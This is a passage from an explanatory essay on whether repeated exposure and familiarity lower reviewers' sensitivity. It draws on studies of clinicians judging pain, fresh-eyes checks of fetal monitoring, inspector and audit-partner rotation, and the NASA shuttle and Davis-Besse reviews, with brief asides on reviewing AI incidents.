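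Grégoire, Coll and colleagues (2016), in *Repeated exposure to others' pain reduces vicarious pain intensity estimation*, asked people how intense the pain was, not just whether there was any, which makes this the closest of these experiments to a severity rating. People who had first seen intense pain gave lower ratings than those who had seen neutral faces. A second experiment added a group who saw frightened faces, to test whether the effect was specific to pain. If the effect were habituation, it should be at least partly specific, and frightened faces should lower ratings less than pain did. They report that fear seemed to lower pain ratings in a similar way, but ratings after fear did not differ from those after neutral faces. The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether the effect is habituation to pain or a more general response to strong emotion.

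These studies show that exposure can lower judgments of pain within a single session, but they are weaker evidence about the effect of 20 years on a ward. Clinicians often learn later which patients had a broken bone or an infection, and such feedback could improve their sensitivity, which ten clips without feedback could hardly do. Prkachin and colleagues acknowledge that researchers know much more about what shifts people's bias in judging pain than about what improves their sensitivity.

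### Does a dampened response help?

Some clinicians would say that a weaker reaction is part of the job. A nurse who felt every patient's pain in full might be unable to change a burn dressing, and health workers often describe becoming "numb" as they learn their skills. In *Physicians down-regulate their pain empathy response*, Decety, Yang and Cheng (2010) interpreted recordings of physicians' brain activity as a sign that they dampen their response. But according to The Psychologist, the team warned that constantly suppressing natural reactions could be stressful for doctors and strain their relationships with patients.

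Gleichgerrcht and Decety found that physicians with more years of experience rated others' pain slightly lower (a correlation of −0.15) but felt no less distress while watching it (−0.01). This suggests that the lower ratings do not protect them from distress. Physicians in the most emotionally demanding specialties, such as oncology and surgery, rated the pain about the same as their colleagues but felt more distress. However, those who couldn't cope may have already left, and distress at a short film may differ from distress at work.

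Underestimating pain may also harm patients. Prkachin and colleagues point out that clinicians control access to pain relief and probably act only when suffering passes some threshold, so a low estimate can leave a patient untreated. Cleeland and colleagues found that cancer patients had poorer pain management when their physicians disagreed with them about the pain.

By contrast, Perreault and Dionne followed people with back pain through four weeks of physiotherapy and found that those whose physiotherapists had underestimated their pain ended up with less pain and better function. Perhaps therapists who rate the pain lower encourage patients to move. But the result could also come from day-to-day variation in pain. Patients who have a bad day at the first visit give unusually high ratings, so their therapists seem to underestimate the pain, and the ratings then tend to fall whatever the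 therapist does.

Cremeans-Smith and colleagues found that older women with osteoarthritis had more confidence in their ability to cope if their rheumatologists underestimated their pain, and less if their husbands did. The same error seems to have different consequences depending on who makes it. Calm may be useful to someone restoring a customer's database after an AI incident. It's harder to see how it helps someone who only has to judge how serious the loss was, since that person has no painful procedure to carry out, as a clinician might.

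### How far to trust the patient's number

Calling a clinician's lower rating an underestimate assumes that the patient's rating is correct. Researchers disagree about whether self-report should be the standard, and Prkachin and colleagues concede that it may be wrong to call observers underestimators on this basis alone. Patients and nurses may also use the scale differently, since a nurse who has treated burns may reserve a 9 for something worse than a fracture. Dirupo and colleagues describe this change in a clinician's frame of reference as a popular explanation of the whole effect.

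Patients can also hide or exaggerate their pain, and clinicians know it. Kappesser, Williams and Prkachin showed physicians and nurses films of patients' faces and measured how far their pain ratings fell below the patients' own on a 15-point scale. Those who saw only the faces rated the pain about 4 points lower than the patients did. The gap was 2.5 points for a second group, who also saw each patient's own rating, and about 3.5 points for a third group, who saw the same ratings but heard that some of the patients were faking to get opioids. The warning therefore undid roughly two thirds of the benefit of knowing the patients' ratings, because it made judges discount everyone. AI veterans who have read many exaggerated incident reports could similarly discount an accurate one.

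The 2004 exposure experiment classified clips by measured facial movement instead of self-report. Facial movement is a firmer standard for whether a face *shows* pain, but people can be in severe pain with a still face. In an earlier study with similar films, observers' ratings were 50 to 80 percent lower than the patients'. Much of that gap may be due to how little a face reveals, since training people to read facial expressions of pain reduced underestimation but did not eliminate it. The exposure experiments are less vulnerable to this problem because they compare groups of observers who saw the same test clips. A flaw in the patients' ratings could not have produced the difference between the groups.

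### Fresh eyes on the fetal heart trace

During many labors, a machine records the baby's heart rate and the mother's contractions as a continuous trace, a method called cardiotocography (CTG). A midwife reads the trace for signs that the baby is short of oxygen. The midwife may spend hours with the same woman and grow used to a slowly changing pattern. British maternity units therefore use a "fresh eyes" check, in which a second clinician regularly reviews the trace while there is still time to act.

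The second clinician may have decades of experience and is fresh only in not having watched this labor. The check therefore addresses familiarity with a particular case, but not habits that everyone on the ward shares.

*Fetal monitoring in labour* (2022) is the national guideline for England from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). In 2022 it recommended that another clinician review in person each hourly assessment of a woman on cardiotocography (CTG), before the next assessment. NICE last updated the guideline in March 2026, and local policies from that year still include the check. Worcestershire Acute Hospitals NHS Trust (2026) lists changes to its fresh-eyes reviews among its guideline amendments, and NHS Wales' *Intrapartum Fetal Surveillance Bundle* (2026) has a section on seeking a second opinion or fresh eyes.

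NICE also guards against gradual drift by telling staff to look back at earlier traces as part of the hourly risk assessment. When midwives listen to the baby's heartbeat at intervals instead of using CTG, NICE calls for a full review if the heart rate has risen by 20 beats a minute or more since the start of labor. If the rate is 120 at first and then 127, 134 and 141 in successive hours, each rise is only 7 beats, and someone who compares each hour with the one before might never become concerned. The rise from the start is 21 beats, which triggers a review. Comparing with a fixed starting point therefore gives some of the protection of a second reader, even if nobody new looks at the readings.

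Experienced clinicians often classify the same fetal heart trace differently, so a second reader can catch something the first missed. But if they disagree because the trace is ambiguous, the second reader may be no more reliable than the first. The benefit of a second reader also depends on whether they form a separate opinion. The table illustrates this with invented figures for 100 traces that should cause concern. A reader who looks properly catches 70 of them. In the third row, the second reader looks properly at only a third of the traces that the first reader passed and accepts the first reader's verdict on the rest. In the last row, both readers have also become less careful and catch only 60 percent when they look.

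| | First reader catches | Second reader adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Two independent readers | 70 | 21 | 91 |
| Second reader usually agrees without looking properly | 70 | 7 | 77 |
| Same, and both are less careful | 60 | 8 | 68 |

In the last row, two readers do worse than one careful reader. *Improving Patient Safety in Hospitals* (Tamuz and Harrison, 2006), which applies two theories of accidents to health care, discusses how this can happen. High-reliability theory treats redundancy, such as having two people check a drug, as a source of safety. Normal accident theory is more skeptical, partly because each person may take less responsibility when someone else is also checking. For example, a midwife might let a doubtful trace pass because a colleague will see it soon, and the colleague might sign it off because the midwife knows the patient.

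Adding a second independent reader can also increase false alarms. If each reader wrongly raises concern about 20 of 100 healthy traces and staff act on either reader's concern, false alarms rise from 20 to 36. Some of these could lead to unnecessary interventions.

In NICE's *Rationale and impact*, the committee worries that staff rely too much on the category they assign to a trace, instead of discussing the wider clinical picture. A second reader who only confirms the category can complete the check without asking about the mother's temperature or the length of the labor. If both readers have signed the same reassuring category, a later investigator cannot tell from the record alone whether the second read the trace independently or merely agreed with the first.

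The experiment by Dirupo and colleagues suggests how other people's opinions may affect a clinical judgment. After rating each painful face, participants saw what the patient and a group of medical practitioners had supposedly said. Half an hour later, they unexpectedly had to rate the faces again. They raised their ratings when either opinion had been higher than their own, but did not consistently lower them when it had been lower. If readers of fetal traces behave the same way, a worried colleague would influence them more than a reassuring one. However, these participants had formed their own opinion before seeing anyone else's, unlike a second reader who sees the first reader's verdict in advance.

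It is difficult to tell from national figures whether the check has made births safer. NHS England's *Saving babies' lives* (2023) includes fetal monitoring as one of six elements, with smoking, fetal growth, fetal movement, preterm birth and diabetes. NHS England has since revised several of the interventions, including three on monitoring. If deaths fell after a hospital adopted the package, researchers could not attribute the fall to fresh eyes. A fair test would have to change only the second review, for example by introducing it in randomly chosen units first.

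Another problem is that investigations of individual births usually start with a baby who came to harm. In *Knowledge of adverse neonatal outcome alters clinicians' interpretation of the intrapartum cardiotocograph*, Ayres-de-Campos and colleagues (2011) found that clinicians judged a trace more severely when they knew the baby had done badly. An investigator who knows the outcome may therefore see an obvious warning that a competent second reader could reasonably have missed during the labor. Reviewers of AI incidents face the same problem when they know that the backup failed.

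A good outcome can also be misleading. If a clinician reading the trace calls for an emergency delivery and the baby is healthy, the alarm may have been false, or the delivery may have prevented harm.

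## Inspectors and auditors who return to the same site

Inspection records list who visited which restaurant or factory, when, and how many faults they reported. Researchers can use them to test the idea behind the maternity ward's fresh-eyes check by comparing returning inspectors with new ones at the same site.

A difference between two inspectors' reports is harder to interpret. Suppose a returning inspector reports eight faults and a new one then reports ten. The returning inspector may have missed two faults, or may have seen them and thought them too trivial to write down. The new inspector may have added two trivial ones to look thorough. The site may also have gotten worse between the visits.

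### Restaurants in Florida

Jin and Lee (2018), in *A Tale of Repetition*, studied restaurant inspections in Florida, where the same inspector sometimes returns and sometimes a new one takes over. New inspectors reported 13 to 18 percent more violations than the previous inspector had reported on their second visit.

Inspectors differ in how strict they are and in what they look for, which could produce such a gap even without a fresh-eyes effect. Differences in strictness should largely cancel out if lenient inspectors replace strict ones about as often as the reverse, but differences in what they look for may not. If one inspector cares mostly about food temperatures, the restaurant will buy better refrigerators, and the remaining faults will be ones this inspector seldom looks for. A successor who cares about cracked tiles will then find many faults.

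Jin and Lee therefore adjusted for inspectors' individual criteria. For example, if an inspector who averages 12 violations per visit replaced one who averages 8, and the count at one restaurant rose from 8 to 13, we would expect four of the five extra violations from the change of person. The remaining one would be attributed to the inspector being new to the restaurant. The 13 to 18 percent is the difference that remained after this adjustment, and they think the likely cause is that inspectors pay more attention on a first visit.

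Improvement at the restaurants cannot explain the result. The new inspector comes after the previous inspector's second visit, so the restaurant has had more time to fix its faults, and the new inspector should find fewer of them. But restaurants could be getting worse if they relax once they know their inspector, and that could explain the result.

The adjustment also accounts only for an inspector's usual strictness. Some inspectors may be deliberately strict on a first visit, to establish their authority or avoid blame for what a predecessor left out, and then ease off. A count of violations would not distinguish them from inspectors who notice more the first time. In signal detection terms, the count does not show whether sensitivity or the criterion has changed.

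Another study of the same inspections makes the attention explanation more plausible. Florida gave its inspectors a handheld device that reminded them of about 1,000 possible violations. Lee and Jin, in *Inspection Technology, Detection and Compliance*, found that inspectors detected 11 percent more violations after adopting it. Inspectors had evidently been leaving out violations they could have recorded, though a long list may also encourage them to record trivial ones. The device increased detected violations by nearly as much as a change of inspector did, which suggests that a good checklist could replace some of what fresh eyes provide.

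The Florida gap also appears early, when the returning inspector has been to the restaurant only once before. The numbing that people worry about in veterans is slower. An inspector with 20 years in the job would go through the same decline at each new restaurant as one hired last month.

### Recalls as an outside check

Neither Florida study had an independent measure of how unsafe the restaurants were. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) came closer to having one. It compared 4,767 US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspections of medical device plants with later product recalls. If an investigator judges plants well, the plants with bad inspection results should have more recalls afterward.

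The result of an investigator's first visit to a plant was highly predictive of recalls, but on repeat visits it was "not nearly as predictive", Ball told Outsourcing-Pharma in *Rotating FDA inspections at manufacturers to reduce medical device recall rate* (2017). This drop is stronger evidence of lower sensitivity than a falling count of faults. If returning investigators had only stopped recording the least serious faults at every plant, bad plants would still have gotten worse results than good ones, and the results would still have predicted recalls. The results could also have become less predictive if investigators had grown so lenient that nearly every plant passed. In the experiments on judging pain, by contrast, exposure changed only the criterion.

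The plants may have changed too. According to INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017), a press release from the journal's publisher, recall risk rose by 21 percent after an investigator's second visit to a plant and by 57 percent after the third. Siemsen suggests that managers who know their investigator may relax their standards. If so, a new investigator would find more faults partly because the plant had more of them.

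The figure for third visits is less certain than the one for second visits, because the study's online appendix lists only 171 third visits, compared with 1,285 second visits and 3,197 first visits. The FDA may also have had reasons for sending the same person back to certain plants. Recalls are an imperfect measure of danger. Someone has to notice a defect and act on it, so a careful company may recall more products than a careless one.

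Ball and colleagues estimate that rotating investigators could prevent about 100 recalls a year for $800,000 in extra travel, or $8,000 per recall prevented. That would be a bargain, but the estimate holds only if repeat visits are a cause of the extra recalls.

### Knowing one factory and knowing the job

In these studies, "experience" means earlier visits to the same place. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) found that auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had visited before, but more when they had more years on the job or more training.

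Short and colleagues analyzed 16,795 audits that one large auditing company conducted at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The auditors checked whether suppliers to international brands followed rules on matters such as child labor, working hours and emergency exits. They recorded whether each possible violation was present, and found an average of 6.5 violations per audit. Missed violations can be deadly, and Short and colleagues cite a factory in Pakistan that auditors certified in 2012, weeks before a fire killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked exits.

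Teams reported 4 percent fewer violations if at least one member had audited the factory before. But teams with longer-serving members reported more. The statistical model predicts 6.1 violations when the longest-serving member has been with the company for two years and 6.7 when that person has been there for six, after which the number levels off. Each additional training course that the best-trained member had taken went with 0.14 more violations.

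Auditors learn different things from general experience than from earlier visits to the same factory. Managers told Short and colleagues that experienced auditors learn techniques such as how to detect child labor even when no children are in the factory that day. Such knowledge is useful in any factory. Auditors who return to a factory also know where its faults were last time, and they may look there again and overlook new ones. They may also have become friendly with its managers.

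The table combines the two results under the model's assumption that an earlier visit lowers the count by the same 4 percent for every team.

| Longest-serving member's time with the company | Nobody has audited this factory before | Someone has audited it before |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Six years | 6.7 | 6.4 |

A team with six years' experience would be expected to report 6.7 violations at a factory it had never visited, but 6.4 at one it had visited before. A team with two years' experience that was new to the factory would report 6.1. Comparing only the newcomers with the returning veterans would hide the effect of familiarity, because the veterans still report more. A comparison of AI safety staff could mislead in the same way if its veterans had both more years in the field and more time with the system that failed. Their expertise could hide the effect of their familiarity,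 or the reverse. If higher counts mean better detection, the best person to review an incident is an experienced colleague from another team.

Short and colleagues also had to allow for changes at the factories. Auditors found an average of 9.1 violations at a factory's first audit in the data, 6.6 at its second and 5.4 at its third. Returning auditors can only appear from the second audit on, so a simple comparison would have made them look far more lenient than they were. The researchers compared each factory with itself over time and adjusted for how many audits it had already had. After this, an earlier visit by a team member lowered the count by about 0.3 violations, while going from a factory's first audit to its second lowered it by about 0.9.

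Some of that decline may not be real improvement. When Short and colleagues left out each factory's first audit, unannounced audits found about 8 percent more violations than announced ones. Factories that had already been audited may have learned what to tidy up before an announced visit.

The 4 percent effect of familiarity is also less certain than the effect of years on the job. It shrank to about 3 percent and lost statistical significance both when the researchers left out first audits and when they looked only at teams of two or more. The effect of years on the job held up in both checks. The effect of training fell by about 40 percent and was no longer significant.

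Short and colleagues may have found a smaller familiarity effect than the one in Florida because of how they measured it. They counted a team as familiar if one member had been to the factory before, even if a colleague was seeing it for the first time. They also could not count visits before 2004, so some of the "new" auditors may have been returning. Both limitations would make the measured effect smaller than the true one.

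The counts also can't show whether the additional violations were serious. Short and colleagues cite earlier research by Bardach and Kagan, who observed that new government inspectors tend to nit-pick because they lack the confidence to judge which violations are dangerous. Experienced inspectors let some harmless ones go. Experience can therefore lead inspectors to notice more faults but also to let more of them go. Noticing more seems to have been the stronger effect among these factory auditors, but Short and colleagues point out that studies of government inspectors have found the more experienced ones to be less stringent.

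Returning auditors may also report less for reasons mostly unrelated to perception. Several managers at auditing companies said that sending the same people back can speed up an audit, and a shorter audit will probably find less. Who paid also mattered, as audits that the supplier or its agent paid for found 8 percent fewer violations than those the buyer paid for, which is twice the effect of an earlier visit.

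### Rotating the partners who audit company accounts

In financial auditing, some governments require fresh eyes by law. The accounting firm partner who leads a company's audit must hand over to a colleague after a fixed period, which is five years in the United States. For similar reasons, the US nuclear regulator limits how long its resident inspectors stay at a plant. Supporters of partner rotation argue that a new partner brings a fresh perspective, and opponents argue that knowledge of the client is lost.

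Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?*, tested this with data from China on audit adjustments, the changes that auditors require to a company's draft accounts. ACCA (2018), a professional body for accountants, reports how often audits led to an adjustment:

| Stage of the partner's time with the client | Audits with an adjustment |
|---|---|
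| New partner's first year | 75% |
| Years unaffected by rotation | 66% |
| Outgoing partner's final year | 77% |

Fresh eyes would explain the rise of 9 percentage points in the new partner's first year, but they are an unlikely explanation for the rise of 11 points in the outgoing partner's final year, because by then that partner has known the client for years. It is more likely that outgoing partners take more care when they know a successor will soon go through their work. The midwife, by contrast, lets a doubtful trace pass because a colleague will check it. Outgoing partners may behave differently because the successor takes over responsibility for the client and has little reason to cover for a predecessor's mistakes. If the first-year rise has a similar cause, rotation may improve audits mainly by making partners accountable to each other.

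The extra adjustments were probably not trivial. Adjustments lowered profits nearly twice as often as they raised them, and the downward ones cut reported profits by 16.2 percent on average. A new partner who wanted to make an impression would have to persuade the client to accept a change of that size. Still, new partners have a reason to adjust doubtful items early, because any problems found later will look like their own mistakes.

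Zhang offers another explanation for the years without rotation. Relationships are important in Chinese business, and a long one may lead to collusion between auditor and client. If so, the long-serving partner saw the faults and let them pass. Rotation would then work by ending that relationship, and the Chinese result would be weak evidence that familiarity makes auditors notice less.

American studies have found much less benefit from changing audit partners. CPA Practice Advisor (2020), a trade publication, describes two that found no significant decline in quality over a partner's five years with a client. One, by Robert Whited and colleagues, found some evidence that quality fell when a new partner took over, perhaps because the new partner knew the client less well.

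The other study, *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* by Gipper, Hail and Leuz, used confidential data from the regulator that oversees auditors. The data covered 3,300 clients and 2,385 mandatory rotations from 2008 to 2014, according to CPA Practice Advisor. The study found little evidence that a fresh look helps. Audit hours rose after a rotation and later fell, so new partners and their teams apparently needed extra work to do about as well as their predecessors.

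However, the new partners may not have come with very fresh eyes. Gipper and colleagues found that firms prepare for a handover by "shadowing", in which the next partner gets to know the client before taking charge. This preserves knowledge of the client, but the successor may also pick up the predecessor's view of what is normal there. The rest of the team may also stay. The study is therefore a better test of rotation as firms practice it than of what a complete stranger would find.

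Litt, Sharma and colleagues (2014), in *Audit Partner Rotation and Financial Reporting Quality*, found that the quality of clients' financial reports was lower in a new partner's first two years than in the outgoing partner's last two. But if outgoing partners are unusually careful at the end, as they seem to be in China, this comparison makes their successors look worse than they are. In the Chinese figures, a new partner's first year is 2 points below the predecessor's last year but 9 points above an ordinary year, so the result depends heavily on the baseline. If a laboratory announced a comparison between its veterans and newcomers, the veterans might similarly be more careful than usual.

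Litt and colleagues also found that the difficulties after a handover varied. At the four largest accounting firms they were concentrated in the first year, while at other firms they lasted at least three years. They also seemed greater in smaller offices and where the auditors did not specialize in the client's industry. Knowing the industry may therefore partly make up for not knowing the company. If the same is true of AI, a laboratory that rotates its incident reviewers would have the least difficulty if it chose people who know similar systems well but have never worked on the one under review.

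## Outside reviewers at NASA and in nuclear power

A single missed fault on a spacecraft or in a nuclear reactor can kill people, so the organizations that run them add reviewers from outside the team that does the work. Investigators have described in detail what such reviewers saw and missed before the losses of the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, and before the discovery of severe corrosion at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio in 2002.

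### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters came in segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings. *An Accident Rooted in History*, by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, traces what happened when it did.

| Date | What engineers found | What NASA and Thiokol did |
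|---|---|---|
| 1977 | In a pressure test, a joint opened where the design said it would close | Thiokol planned no further tests of the problem, while a NASA engineer called leaving the design alone "unacceptable" |
| November 1981 | Hot gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a primary O-ring on the second flight | Nobody reported it at the top-level review before the third flight |
| December 1982 | Tests showed that the second O-ring might not work as a backup | NASA reclassified the joint, then waived its own rule requiring a backup |
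| February 1984 | Gas had damaged rings in two joints on one flight | Officials accepted erosion up to a calculated maximum of 0.090 inches, because a test ring had sealed with 0.095 inches missing |
| January 1985 | On the coldest launch so far, gas got past a primary ring | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but is acceptable" |
| June 1985 | A primary ring from an April flight had lost 0.171 inches and had never sealed | NASA imposed a formal launch constraint, then waived it for six flights in a row |

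The original design allowed no damage to the rings, so the first loss of 0.053 inches was already a failure by that standard. The accepted amount of damage still rose to 0.090 inches. When a ring then lost nearly twice that, officials blamed a faulty leak check and kept flying. A midwife who compares each hour's heart rate only with the hour before can miss a slow rise in the same way.

One of NASA's safety checks made the damage more common. Before each flight, technicians blew air into the joints to test the seals. Higher pressure made the test more reliable, but it also blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings from hot gas. In the joints at the booster's nozzle, the share of flights with damage rose from 12 to 56 percent after the first increase in pressure and to 88 percent after the second. Engineers at both organizations knew about this side effect.

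Even so, the people involved had reasons to feel reassured. Vaughan, in *System Effects*, describes the warnings they received as mixed, weak or routine. A flight with damage was often followed by one with less or none, so engineers thought they had fixed the problem. Some of the worst damage had such unusual causes that engineers did not expect it to happen again. Once damage was frequent, it looked like normal operation. NASA did stop flights for problems it recognized as clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct.

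Vaughan also rejects the idea that managers broke the rules to keep to the schedule. As Vaughan told Discover's *Looking Back at the Challenger Disaster*, people at NASA believed it would be safe to fly if they followed all the rules. They held the required reviews, and senior officials signed the 1983 waiver of the backup rule. But the Presidential Commission found no mention of the 1985 launch constraint or its waivers in the briefing documents for any launch review. A compliance audit might have caught such omissions, but it would probably have missed the larger problem, that staff had come to accept more damage through the reviews themselves.

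The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Presidential Commission, compared the decisions to Russian roulette, in which surviving one shot is little evidence that the next will be safe. Vaughan disagrees in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, arguing that nobody was playing Russian roulette, because engineering analysis and successful flights had convinced people that it was safe to fly. The two views are compatible, since Feynman was describing how much a safe flight proves and Vaughan was describing what the people involved believed they were doing.

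### Alarmed veterans and a newcomer's memo

NASA heard from a newcomer before the Challenger accident. In July 1985, soon after Richard Cook joined the agency's budget office, his supervisor, Michael Mann, asked him to find out what the O-ring problem might cost. Cook's memo reported serious concerns about safety. Mann told the Presidential Commission in February 1986 that he had discussed the memo with engineers and felt afterward that it might overstate the concerns. After the engineers assured him that the right people were handling the problem, his office largely stopped working on it.

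Cook testified that his memo reported what he had heard from the engineers and was not his own judgment, so the alarm in it came from veterans rather than from a newcomer's fresh view. By the fall, after hearing of a flight with no erosion, Cook was less alarmed and was telling his managers that the repair might be less serious than it had seemed.

Some of the most alarmed people at Thiokol had long experience. Robert Ebeling, who had worked on solid rocket motors for almost 25 years, began a report in October 1985 with the word "HELP!" and came to believe that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the seals. Roger Boisjoly, another engineer, had warned in July that a failure could cost lives. A comparison of veterans and newcomers that year might well have shown that the veterans were more worried. The important division was between the engineers who worked on the seals and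 the managers who decided whether to fly.

Information was also lost on its way to those managers. NASA reviewed each launch at four levels, and the upper levels brought in people from outside the booster project. According to the Presidential Commission, an 18-page analysis of the O-rings in February 1985 mentioned cold weather, but it was reduced to a single chart at the top level that did not mention temperature, so senior officials could not take a fresh look at that evidence. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, where the way an organization divides its work hides a problem even when nobody is trying to conceal it. NASA's external safety panel was independent, but it visited infrequently and did not hear about problems that NASA's engineers considered minor.

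A clerical error further hid the problem. In December 1985, Thiokol asked NASA to close its file on the erosion. The Commission asked the engineer who had recommended the closure why he did so before the repair was finished, and he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." NASA's booster managers testified that they had rejected the request, but the tracking system listed the problem as closed five days before Challenger's last launch. The launch constraint therefore did not come up at the final review.

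### Feynman's reading of the same record

Feynman came to the shuttle from outside the space program. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose only one.

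The engineers also disagreed with each other. Feynman collected these estimates of the chance that the shuttle's main engines would cause a mission to fail:

| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure per mission |
|---|---|
| An independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
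| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

Exposure alone does not explain these figures. Rocketdyne's engineers presumably knew the engines best, yet their estimate was about a thirtieth of Marshall's. They may have had better information, or more reason to believe in their own product. Managers, who were further from the hardware, gave the lowest estimate. Researchers who recorded AI safety staff's experience but not their roles could easily mistake a difference like this for habituation.

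The shuttle's clean record before Challenger was too short to settle whether the managers or the engineers had the better estimate. Even with a 1 in 100 chance of disaster per flight, there was a 79 percent chance that the first 24 flights would all succeed. The shuttle's full record is a better reference standard. NASA flew 135 missions and lost two, or about 1 in 68, which is close to the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100. If the managers' figure had been right, the chance of losing at least two would have been about one in a million. However, neither loss began in the main engines, so the estimates in the table are harder to score.

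Feynman questioned terms that insiders had stopped questioning. Officials claimed a "safety factor of three" for the O-rings because gas had eroded them to only a third of the depth at which a ring would fail. Feynman replied that if a bridge is supposed to carry a load undamaged and a beam cracks a third of the way through under that load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. The officials' calculation also relied on a formula fitted to scattered data. Some measurements were twice what the formula predicted, so the next flight could easily have done twice the expected damage.

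Feynman also considered evidence from outside the program. NASA's range safety officer had found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, about 1 in 25. Allowing for early design errors and special care, Feynman thought a rate somewhat below 1 in 100 might be achievable, but not 1 in 1,000. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no crew and that success on a crewed flight was necessarily very likely. Feynman asked whether they meant that success was likely or that it ought to be.

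The Commission found another pattern that insiders had missed. The night before the launch, with very cold weather forecast, managers compared the temperatures of flights that had suffered O-ring damage. Those ranged from 53 to 75 degrees Fahrenheit, with no obvious trend. But they left out the flights without damage. For the joints between booster segments, the full record looks like this:

| Temperature of the joints | Flights | Flights with damage |
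|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

If temperature had made no difference, there would have been about a 1 in 300 chance that the four coldest flights were all among the seven damaged ones. At Challenger's launch the joints were at 31 degrees, 22 degrees colder than on any earlier flight. An insider could have spotted the link between cold and damage by asking about the undamaged flights.

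### Columbia and the NASA Engineering and Safety Center

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's external fuel tank during launch and hit the shuttle's wing. The shuttle broke apart on its return to Earth. A few days later, the shuttle program's manager, Ron Dittemore, held up a piece of foam about the same size and said he doubted that the foam strike had caused the accident. "We were comfortable with it," he said.

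Vaughan, who worked on the staff of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, describes how that comfort developed. NASA had expected launches to damage the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles and had budgeted for replacing them, so when foam damaged tiles on the first flight in 1981, engineers treated it as a maintenance problem. Foam came off the part of the tank that later shed the fatal piece on about 10 percent of the flights with usable images, and all those shuttles had returned safely.

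Many memos had expressed concern about the O-rings, but Vaughan found no comparable record for foam. Foam damage had been considered routine since the first flight, so veterans and newcomers at NASA would probably have rated it similarly. Vaughan observes that newcomers who do object may give way once colleagues explain the reasoning and say this is how things are done. Vaughan therefore recommends that organizations employ outside sociologists and anthropologists to study their culture, and replace them every year before they come to share it.

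NASA had tried to strengthen independent review after Challenger. The Presidential Commission had recommended a safety office with its own funding and direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA created the office but did not give it full authority, and local safety staff still got their funding from the programs they were checking. Later budget cuts reduced the number of safety staff again.

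After the Columbia accident, NASA set up the NASA Engineering and Safety Center to give engineers across the agency a second opinion. One of its tasks was to recheck recurring problems that engineers had classified as harmless. It planned a common database going back to the start of the shuttle program, so that reviewers could compare a problem with its first appearance instead of its most recent one. AI companies could also recheck old incident reports, including those that staff closed as unimportant.

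Vaughan was unsure whether the center, which could examine decisions afresh, would have enough influence to overturn long-settled judgments about risk while NASA was still under pressure to fly. According to Vaughan, NASA had started designing the center before the investigation board published its recommendations. The board wanted a different body, an authority with complete control over technical requirements and no responsibility for cost or schedule, and NASA had to begin work on that separately.

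### Davis-Besse: a picture of the damage

Reviewers from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), called resident inspectors, work on site at nuclear plants every day. During a refueling outage in 2000, the resident inspector at Davis-Besse saw a picture of the reactor that showed rust and boric acid deposits on the vessel head, the reactor's six-inch-thick steel lid. In March 2002, the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, found a hole the size of a pineapple in that lid. The acid had eaten through to a steel lining less than a third of an inch thick, which had begun to bulge and crack.

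*Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, includes the 2000 picture and examines why the NRC did not act. The water that cools this kind of reactor contains boric acid. It had leaked through cracked tubes in the lid, and the acid corroded the steel for at least four years. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water, and its core might have melted if the backup systems had also failed. In a preliminary analysis, the NRC estimated that the lid would have held for another 2 to 13 months.

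The senior resident inspector knew during the outage that there was boric acid on the head, according to notes that Starefos circulated to fellow investigators (*Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force Meeting*, 2002). Inspectors also knew that deposits were clogging the plant's air monitors. According to GAO, they did not realize what these signs could mean, so they did not fully report them to colleagues, some of whom might have recognized the danger.

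The inspectors lacked the knowledge to interpret the boric acid deposits, although the NRC had known for decades that the acid could corrode reactor parts and had written to plant owners about it in 1988. An inspector newly arrived from another plant might have been more curious about the deposits but no better at interpreting them. The audits of factories that supply international brands suggested that the best reviewer is an experienced person from elsewhere. The NRC employed such people, but they never got a full report.

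Even a full report might not have prompted the NRC to act. Its officials told GAO that the agency would have acted only if it had considered the signs a significant safety concern. The NRC also rated FirstEnergy a good performer, which led to fewer inspections and questions. A good reputation can therefore sustain itself, because the regulator finds fewer problems when it inspects less often.

The search that finally exposed the damage began in 2001 at another plant, Oconee in South Carolina, where inspections found large cracks in the same kind of tubes. The cracks ran around the tubes instead of along them, which could make a tube snap. The NRC asked the owners of similar reactors to inspect their tubes by the end of the year or explain why they could safely wait. FirstEnergy asked to wait until its planned shutdown at the end of March. The NRC drafted an order to shut down FirstEnergy's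 plant, then agreed to a compromise date in mid-February.

GAO asked three professors of nuclear engineering to examine how the NRC had reached that decision. They concluded that the NRC's estimate of the risk was too uncertain to be of much use. GAO considered the estimate too low, yet it was still above the level that the NRC generally accepts. The NRC required a great deal of evidence before closing a plant. In its 28-year history it had ordered only one operating plant to shut down, in 1987, after finding control room staff asleep.

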